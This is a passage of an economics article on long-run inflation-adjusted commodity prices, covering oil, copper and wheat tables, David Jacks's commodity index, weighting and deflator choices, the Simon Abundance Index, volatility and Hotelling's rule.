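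The United States responded with its own controls on tungsten scrap exports. According to Argus Media's *US tungsten scrap export curbs raise concern* (2026), traders warned that American plants could not process all the scrap kept in the country, so the controls could cause a surplus there while manufacturers elsewhere went short. French toolmakers have been making do with worn cutting tools. Mining companies are reviving tungsten deposits in Spain and Portugal and the Dolphin mine in Australia, which cheap Chinese metal helped to close in the early 1990s.

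## The real price record since 1946

The peaks of 2008 and 2026 look much less unusual beside eighty years of inflation-adjusted prices. The table below converts oil prices to 2025 dollars by multiplying each year's price by 321.9, the CPI for 2025, and dividing by that year's CPI. For example, the 1950 price of $2.51 a barrel becomes $2.51 × 321.9/24.1, or about $34.

The price of American crude at the well comes from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA)'s *Crude Oil Domestic First Purchase Prices, Selected Years, 1949-2010* and *Domestic crude oil first purchase prices* for most years, and from older government figures for 1946, 1972 and 1974. The world market columns give what American refiners paid for imported crude up to 2008, from EIA's *Crude Oil Refiner Acquisition Costs, 1968-2011* (2012), and the average price of Brent from 2016. The figure for 2026 is the October forecast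 in EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). The CPI comes from the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-*, except for 2026, which is the January to June average from US Inflation Calculator's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U) from 1913 to 2026*.

| Year | CPI | US crude, nominal | US crude, 2025 dollars | World market, nominal | World market, 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
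| 1946 | 19.5 | $1.41 | $23 | – | – |
| 1950 | 24.1 | $2.51 | $34 | – | – |
| 1972 | 41.8 | $3.39 | $26 | $3.22 | $25 |
| 1974 | 49.3 | $6.87 | $45 | $12.52 | $82 |
| 1980 | 82.4 | $21.59 | $84 | $33.89 | $132 |
| 1986 | 109.6 | $12.51 | $37 | $14.00 | $41 |
| 1998 | 163.0 | $10.87 | $21 | $12.04 | $24 |
| 2008 | 215.3 | $94.04 | $141 | $92.77 | $139 |
| 2016 | 240.0 | $38.29 | $51 | $44 | $59 |
| 2020 | 258.8 | $36.86 | $46 | $42 | $52 |
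| 2022 | 292.7 | $93.97 | $103 | $101 | $111 |
| 2025 | 321.9 | – | – | $69 | $69 |
| 2026 | 330.7 | – | – | $96 | $93 |

The two prices differ most in 1974 and 1980, when the US government held down the price of most domestic oil. Small, nearly exhausted wells in Illinois were exempt from the controls, and their oil sold for an average of $9.35 in 1974, according to *Historical Crude Oil Prices (Table)*. The world market columns better reflect what oil was worth in those years.

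Copper and wheat prices followed quite different paths. The copper prices are US producers' averages up to 1986 and London averages after that. The wheat prices are what American farmers received for each year's harvest.

| Year | Copper, per tonne, 2025 dollars | Wheat, per bushel, 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | $5,000 | $31.40 |
| 1950 | $6,300 | $26.70 |
| 1972 | $8,700 | $13.60 |
| 1974 | $11,100 | $26.70 |
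| 1980 | $8,700 | $15.30 |
| 1986 | $4,300 | $7.10 |
| 1998 | $3,300 | $5.20 |
| 2008 | $10,400 | $10.10 |
| 2016 | $6,500 | $5.20 |
| 2020 | $7,700 | $6.30 |
| 2022 | $9,700 | $9.70 |
| 2025 | $9,900 | about $5 |

The real price of wheat fell 84% between 1946 and 2025. Part of that fall reflects the starting year, when postwar food shortages in Europe and Asia had created great demand for American grain. But wheat was also 63% cheaper in 2025 than in 1972, before the grain crisis. The real price of copper roughly doubled between 1946 and 2025, but price caps had held it down for most of 1946. Copper was only about 14% more expensive in 2025 than in 1972.

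### How the end years change the answer

The average yearly change between two years is

yearly change = (end price / start price)^(1/number of years) − 1

For world oil from 1972 to 1980, this is (132.4/24.8)^(1/8) − 1, or 23.3% a year. The same formula gives very different results for other pairs of years:

| Years | Price used | Yearly change in real price |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–1972 | US crude | +0.4% |
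| 1950–1972 | US crude | −1.1% |
| 1972–1980 | US crude | +15.8% |
| 1972–1980 | World market | +23.3% |
| 1980–2025 | World market | −1.4% |
| 1998–2025 | World market | +4.0% |
| 1974–2025 | World market | −0.3% |
| 1974–2026 | World market | +0.3% |

Correct price figures can be used to argue that oil was running out if the series starts in 1972 or 1998, or that it wasn't if the series starts in 1980.

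The last two rows differ by a single year, but one shows a fall in price and the other a rise. In February 2026, before the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, EIA (2026) expected Brent to average $58 that year. At that level, the real price of oil would have fallen by about 0.7% a year since 1974. The war therefore turned a fifty-year decline into a small rise, although the amount of oil in the ground was practically the same either way.

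### Jacks's index

A record that covers many commodities and uses every year is less exposed to this problem. The economic historian David Jacks has compiled one going back to 1850. The latest version, in *From boom to bust* (Jacks 2024), covers 42 commodities up to 2023. Jacks estimates that real commodity prices rose by 47% from 1950 to 2023, or 0.53% a year. The rise to 2023 was 41% from 1900 and 16% from 1975.

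These are modest increases, but they contradict the common belief among economists that raw materials become steadily cheaper. The average also combines groups that moved in opposite directions. Jacks (2013), in *From Boom to Bust*, whose revised edition runs to 2015, estimated a long-run trend for each of 40 commodities. These are some of the changes in that trend up to 2015:

| Commodity | Since 1900 | Since 1950 | Since 1975 |
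|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum | +339% | +152% | +82% |
| Natural gas | +92% | +370% | +79% |
| Gold | +95% | +169% | +104% |
| Copper | −29% | +7% | 0% |
| Iron ore | −24% | −11% | −39% |
| Aluminium | −90% | −57% | −47% |
| Beef | +82% | +13% | −32% |
| Wheat | −81% | −77% | −59% |
| Rice | −80% | −72% | −59% |
| Rubber | −95% | −63% | −44% |

Energy and precious metals became more expensive, while grains and crops such as rubber, cotton and coffee became much cheaper. Some other metals and minerals rose in price and others fell. Jacks contrasts "commodities in the ground" with "commodities to be grown", but this distinction depends heavily on fuels and precious metals. Without energy, the price trend for commodities in the ground is much flatter.

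Some of the large price increases reflect causes other than depletion. Natural gas was cheap in 1950 partly because few pipelines connected the wells to cities, so producers burned off gas they could not sell. Investors buy gold as a store of value, and the US government fixed its price from 1934 until the early 1970s. Oil is the most important case, and its price trend includes the change from a market that Texas regulators and a few companies kept stable to one in which OPEC limited output.

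### Trend, cycle and boom

Jacks splits the price of each commodity into three parts that add up:

ln(real price) = long-run trend + medium-run cycle + short-run movement

Taking logarithms lets percentage changes be added instead of multiplied. Suppose the trend price of a metal is $100, a long cycle has raised it by 30%, and a short boom adds another 20%. The market price is $100 × 1.3 × 1.2, or $156. In natural logarithms, this is 4.61 + 0.26 + 0.18 = 5.05.

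Jacks splits each price record into parts with a band-pass filter, a statistical method that treats the record as a sum of waves and sorts them by length. Waves longer than 70 years make up the trend, waves of 20 to 70 years the cycle, and shorter waves the short-run movement.

The first two cycles in the index ran from 1903 to 1932 and from 1965 to 1996. The third began in 1996 and was near its low by 2023. Jacks links them to the industrialisation of the United States, the rebuilding of Europe and Japan, and the growth of Chinese cities. Each time, prices stayed above their trend until supply caught up with demand, then fell below the trend. The best-known forecasts of exhaustion, from 1967 to 1980, came in the first half of the second cycle, and Simon won his bet during the second half.

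Jacks identifies booms and busts by how far the short-run movement is from its average, in standard deviations, a measure of its usual spread. A boom is a run of years in which the movement is more than 1.282 standard deviations above average, which happens by chance 10% of the time if the movements follow a bell curve. It also includes neighbouring years in which the movement stays more than 1 standard deviation above average. Busts are defined the same way for movements below average. By this rule, the index had nine booms and nine busts between 1900 and 2015. The 40 commodities taken individually had 326 booms and 276 busts.

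The filter has two weaknesses. It sorts price movements by how long they last, not by cause, so a cartel that held prices up for 70 years would appear as part of the trend. And a 116-year record covers fewer than two 70-year waves, so a very slow swing looks the same as a permanent rise.

The result also depends somewhat on the final year of data. When Jacks ended the data in 2010, at the top of the cycle, the estimated trend for that year was 16% higher than with data up to 2015. The estimated dates of the cycles changed less, except that nobody could have seen in 2010 that the peak had arrived.

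### The weights

The choice of weights, meaning how much each commodity counts in the index, makes a large difference too. In an earlier column on 32 commodities, with data to 2013, Jacks compared weights based on the value of world production in 1975 with weights based on 2011:

| Rise in real prices up to 2013 | 1975 weights | 2011 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Since 1900 | 166% | 245% |
| Since 1950 | 118% | 178% |
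| Since 1975 | 11% | 39% |

The 2011 weights give larger increases because they are based on value of production, which is higher for commodities whose prices have risen sharply. Oil made up 36% of the value of the 40 commodities in 2011, a year of very high prices. Jacks therefore considers the 2011 weights unsatisfactory and prefers the 1975 weights as a compromise between these and equal weights, which would count rye as much as oil.

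Both columns show much larger rises than the later estimate of 47% since 1950. The column covered fewer commodities, and prices in 2013 were still close to their peak. It also compared actual prices, while the later figures are for the trend with the cycle removed.

Three prices from the tables above are enough to show how weights work. Between 1950 and 2025 the real price of oil multiplied by 2.06 (from US crude to Brent), that of copper by 1.57 and that of wheat by 0.19. With equal weights the average is

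(2.06 + 1.57 + 0.19)/3 = 1.27

so prices rose by 27%. In 2011, by Jacks's figures, the world produced $3,157 billion worth of oil, $147 billion of copper and $164 billion of wheat. With those weights, oil counts for 91% and the index rises by 95%. Without oil, the average of copper and wheat falls by 12%.

The right weights for a price index depend on its purpose. Production weights are suitable for measuring what the world economy pays for its materials, since a doubling in the price of oil matters far more than a doubling in the price of rye. For a family that spends half its income on rice, the price of rice is far more relevant. Jacks's index also includes steel, which made up 20% of the total in 2011, as well as the iron ore and coal used to make it.

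### Studies that found falling prices

In 1950 the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch and the German-born British economist Hans Singer separately argued that raw materials tend to become cheaper relative to manufactured goods, which worried them because poor countries exported coffee or tin and bought machines. One reason was that people spend a smaller share of their income on food and raw materials as they grow richer. Prebisch also argued that industrial workers kept the gains from higher productivity as higher wages, while competition among producers of raw materials passed their gains on to buyers abroad. The Prebisch–Singer thesis was almost the reverse of the neo-Malthusian view, because the danger was that raw materials would become too cheap.

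Later studies mostly supported a decline. The economists Paul Cashin and John McDermott found in 2002 that *The Economist*'s index of industrial commodities had fallen by about 1% a year in real terms between 1862 and 1999, a total fall of about three-quarters, according to Econlib's *Long-Run Commodity Prices*. An index devised by the World Bank economists Enzo Grilli and Maw Cheng Yang, which covers metals, food and other farm products but not fuels, fell by about 0.8% a year from 1900 to 2003.

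Jacks gives three reasons why his results differ from Cashin and McDermott's. Their index weights commodities by the value of world imports rather than production. Only 11 of its 18 commodities are among his 40. Most importantly, it covers only metals and crops such as cotton and rubber, so it omits the fuels whose prices rose most and includes the group of crops whose prices fell most.

The start and end dates probably also contributed to the decline. In 1862 the American Civil War had cut off most of British mills' cotton supply, making one of the main industrial materials extremely expensive. In 1999 prices were near the bottom of a cycle. Fitting a trend through all the years reduces the influence of the end points, but high prices at the start and low prices at the end still tilt the line downwards.

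Cashin and McDermott thought the decline had little practical importance because it was so small compared with the swings in price. David Harvey and three colleagues reached a more cautious version of the Prebisch–Singer result in 2010. They studied 25 commodities over as much as four centuries and found a significant downward trend in 11 of them for at least part of the period.

The most common finding for metals is no clear price trend. The economist Martin Stuermer studied copper, lead, tin, zinc and oil from 1840 to 2014 and found that their prices returned in the long run to stable or declining trends. Pretis and colleagues tested 48 minerals and found that the price trend was indistinguishable from zero for all but thallium, which ranks 46th of the 48 in value of output. The ratio of reserves to output fell only for iron ore and soda ash, in both cases because output had grown.

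They argue that their method was powerful enough to find trends because it found rising output for most minerals. This is only partly reassuring, because prices fluctuate much more than output does. The same method can detect a slow rise in output and miss an equally slow rise in price.

### Which deflator to use

Prebisch and Singer compared commodities with manufactured goods, while Jacks compares them with everything that American consumers buy. Suppose the prices of a metal and of manufactured goods both double while the price of services quadruples. The metal has kept its value against manufactured goods, but if consumers spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on services, their basket triples in price and the metal is a third cheaper in real terms. Service prices have usually risen faster than the prices of manufactured goods, so a commodity that kept pace with manufactured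 goods would show a fall against the CPI.

The choice between two broad measures of American prices also matters. Using the GDP deflator, EIA finds that the real price of American crude was 3.9 times as high in 2010 as in 1950. With the CPI, it was 3.3 times as high. The difference in growth is about 0.3 percentage points a year, more than half of Jacks's estimate of the trend for all commodities since 1950.

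Many economists also believe that the CPI has overstated inflation. In 1996 a commission led by Michael Boskin estimated the overstatement at about 1.1 percentage points a year, partly because the index allowed too little for new and better products. The BLS has since improved its methods. As Jacks points out, a barrel of oil or a tonne of copper has hardly changed in quality, so if the CPI overstates inflation, CPI-adjusted figures understate the rise in real commodity prices.

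Small errors in measured inflation add up over decades. If the CPI had overstated inflation by half a point a year since 1950, Jacks's 47% rise would become 112%. The correction would affect large changes less, and the fall in the price of wheat since 1950 would shrink only from 81% to 73%.

The correction also changes what the real price means. If televisions improve faster than copper mining, copper becomes more expensive relative to televisions, even as each tonne takes less effort to produce. The real price of a material can therefore rise because mining has improved more slowly than other industries, rather than because mining has become harder.

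### Time prices and the Simon Abundance Index

Time prices, the hours of work needed to buy a commodity, have no deflator and have fallen much faster than real prices. In *The Simon Abundance Index*, Pooley and Tupy (2018) tracked 50 commodities from 1980 to 2017. The average real price fell by 36.3%, while the average time price, calculated from average world income, fell by 64.7%.

The real price fell to 0.637 of its old level and the time price to 0.353, so real hourly income must have risen by a factor of 0.637/0.353, or about 1.8. Rising income accounts for somewhat more than half of the fall in the time price, measured in logarithms.

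Pooley and Tupy then combine the time price with population. An hour of work bought 1/0.353, or 2.83 times as much in 2017 as in 1980, and there were 1.69 times as many people. Multiplying gives

2.83 × 1.69 = 4.80

so the index rose from 100 to 480. They conclude that resources became 379.6% more abundant.

The 2.83 is a reasonable measure of what an average person could afford. Multiplying it by population is harder to defend, because this adds up everybody's purchasing power, and the index would have risen by 69% even if no commodity had become easier to buy. Pooley and Tupy want to test Simon's claim that more people make resources more plentiful, but an index that rises automatically with population cannot be used to test it. Their comparison of time prices with population growth is fairer, though both could have moved for other reasons, such as the spread of better technology.

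Starting in 1980 also exaggerates the fall in real prices, just as it helped Simon win his bet. A study of the same commodities starting in 1998 would have shown a much smaller fall, or perhaps a rise.

### War and volatility

In a 2011 study of price records going back to 1700, Jacks, Kevin O'Rourke and Jeffrey Williamson found little evidence that commodity prices had become more volatile. Commodity prices had always been more volatile than those of manufactured goods, even in the eighteenth century, before large industrial firms could set their own prices. Volatility was much greater when war or restrictive trade policy isolated countries from each other than when world markets were open.

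Trade reduces volatility by spreading a local shortage over more buyers and sellers. A failed harvest that cuts one country's grain by 20% might cut the supply of a whole trading region by only 2%. When a war closes the ports, the people of that country bear the entire loss, while farmers elsewhere have grain they can't ship. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 divided the oil market in this way.

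Jacks's commodity price index had no booms or busts between 1938 and 1969. Governments capped many prices during the Second World War, and afterwards fixed exchange rates, a fixed gold price and Texas oil quotas kept markets calm. Jacks suspects that holding down gold and oil prices for so long contributed to the turbulence of the 1970s and 1980s. The calm years therefore should not be treated as normal for commodity markets.

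Volatility also makes trends hard to detect. According to Databoks' *World crude oil price trends 1960 2025*, the average price of oil rose by 291% in 1974 and by 140% in 1979, and fell by 47% in both 1986 and 2015. Suppose that a typical yearly change in some real price is 20%, up or down, and that each year's change is independent of the last. The average change over n years then has a margin of uncertainty, the standard error, of

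20% / √n

With 75 years of prices, the standard error of the trend is 2.3 percentage points a year. Statisticians usually want a trend to be about twice its standard error before they trust it, so they would trust only a trend of more than 4.6% a year. They would need about 6,400 years of prices to confirm a trend of 0.5% a year.

The calculation assumes that prices follow a random walk, with no tendency to return to an earlier level. If high prices bring new supply and low prices close mines, prices do return, and a century may be enough to reveal a slow trend. The economists Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan argued about this, as Caplan reported on Econlib. Cowen thought that a century of falling prices was a coincidence, because traders would already have exploited any predictable trend. Caplan replied that storage and trading costs leave room for trends that nobody can profit from.

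Caplan's reply is stronger for falling prices than for rising ones, because traders who expect a rise can buy metal now and store it, while those who expect a slow fall cannot bring next century's supply to market today.

### Averages, omitted years and models

Ten-year averages reduce the influence of a single war. These are the averages of the yearly real price of American crude at the well:

| Years | Average price, 2025 dollars |
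|---|---|
| 1955–64 | $32 |
| 1965–74 | $29 |
| 1975–84 | $70 |
| 1985–94 | $41 |
| 1995–2004 | $40 |
| 2005–14 | $114 |
| 2015–24 | $71 |

On this measure, oil cost almost the same in the latest decade as in the decade after the first oil shock. But price controls kept the American average down until 1981. Imported oil averaged about $96 in 1975–84, so oil became cheaper on the world market.

Averaging works only if shocks cancel out within the chosen period, which is a reasonable assumption for a panic lasting a few months but not for a cycle lasting thirty years. The average nearly tripled between 1995–2004 and 2005–14, so comparing only those two rows would be as misleading as comparing 1998 with 2008.

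Leaving out war years assumes that a war affects prices only while it lasts, and that everyone agrees when it began and ended. For oil the result depends on those dates:

| Years left out | Average for 1975–84 | Average for 2015–24 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $70 | $71 | +2% |
| 1979–81 and 2022, when fighting or revolution sent prices up | $63 | $67 | +6% |
| 1980–84 and 2022–24, all the years of the Iran–Iraq and Ukraine wars | $48 | $64 | +34% |

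The third row removes the early 1980s, when oil was expensive partly because of the Iranian revolution, which came before the war. It also keeps five years in which American controls held the price down. The reruns of the Simon–Ehrlich wager had the same problem, where dropping bets that ended in a war favoured Simon.

Statistical models of shocks use every year of data and try to attribute each price movement to a cause. Jacks and Stuermer found in 2018 that shifts in demand had moved commodity prices far more than shifts in supply, and increasingly so. In a study by Stuermer alone, a demand shock affected mineral prices for up to 15 years and a supply shock for at most five. If that is right, a price trend measured over 20 or 30 years will reflect the world's industrial history much more than its geology.

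Such models need assumptions about how quickly producers and buyers respond, which Kilian and Hamilton disagreed about. The models also start from a trend and explain the departures from it. OPEC has restricted output, with varying success, for half a century. A model that treats each new cut as a shock can remove the cut's temporary effect, but any lasting effect of the cartel will stay in the trend. No purely statistical method can separate that lasting effect from the effect of using up the cheapest oil fields. The cost of finding and producing new barrels, which Adelman used as evidence, is a better guide.

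### Whether prices give enough warning

Prices might stay low until a resource is almost gone and then rise steeply. Pretis and colleagues accept this possibility, and Hotelling's rule allows it.

How early a price should respond depends on the interest rate. Suppose that everyone knows a metal will run out on a certain date, and that a tonne kept until then will earn its owner an extra $1,000. The value of that extra profit today is $1,000 divided by (1 + r) once for every year of waiting, where r is the interest rate:

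| Years until exhaustion | Value today at 5% interest | Value today at 10% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $614 | $386 |
| 20 | $377 | $149 |
| 50 | $87 | $9 |
| 100 | $8 | $0.07 |

If the metal sells for $10,000 a tonne, exhaustion in fifty years raises its current price by less than 1%, too little to detect among ordinary price swings. Exhaustion in ten years raises it by 4 to 6%, which is still less than a typical yearly change. The effect is much larger for a material with no substitute. If the extra profit were $100,000 a tonne, exhaustion in fifty years would add $8,700 at 5% interest and nearly double the current price.

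The objection is therefore a good one against using low prices in 2025 to rule out trouble in 2100. It is a much weaker defense of the 1970s forecasts, which were about the next few decades. If the world had been on course to run out of oil in 1990, as the exponential index in *The Limits to Growth* implied, owners would have had strong reason to hold oil back in 1986. Instead, the real price on the world market that year was half its 1974 level.

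Traders can also be wrong about the future, and if none of them expects a shortage, prices will not rise in anticipation of one. Pretis and colleagues found that the ratio of reserves to output stayed mostly steady. This is useful extra evidence, because the ratio would have fallen if companies had struggled to replace what they mined, whatever traders expected.
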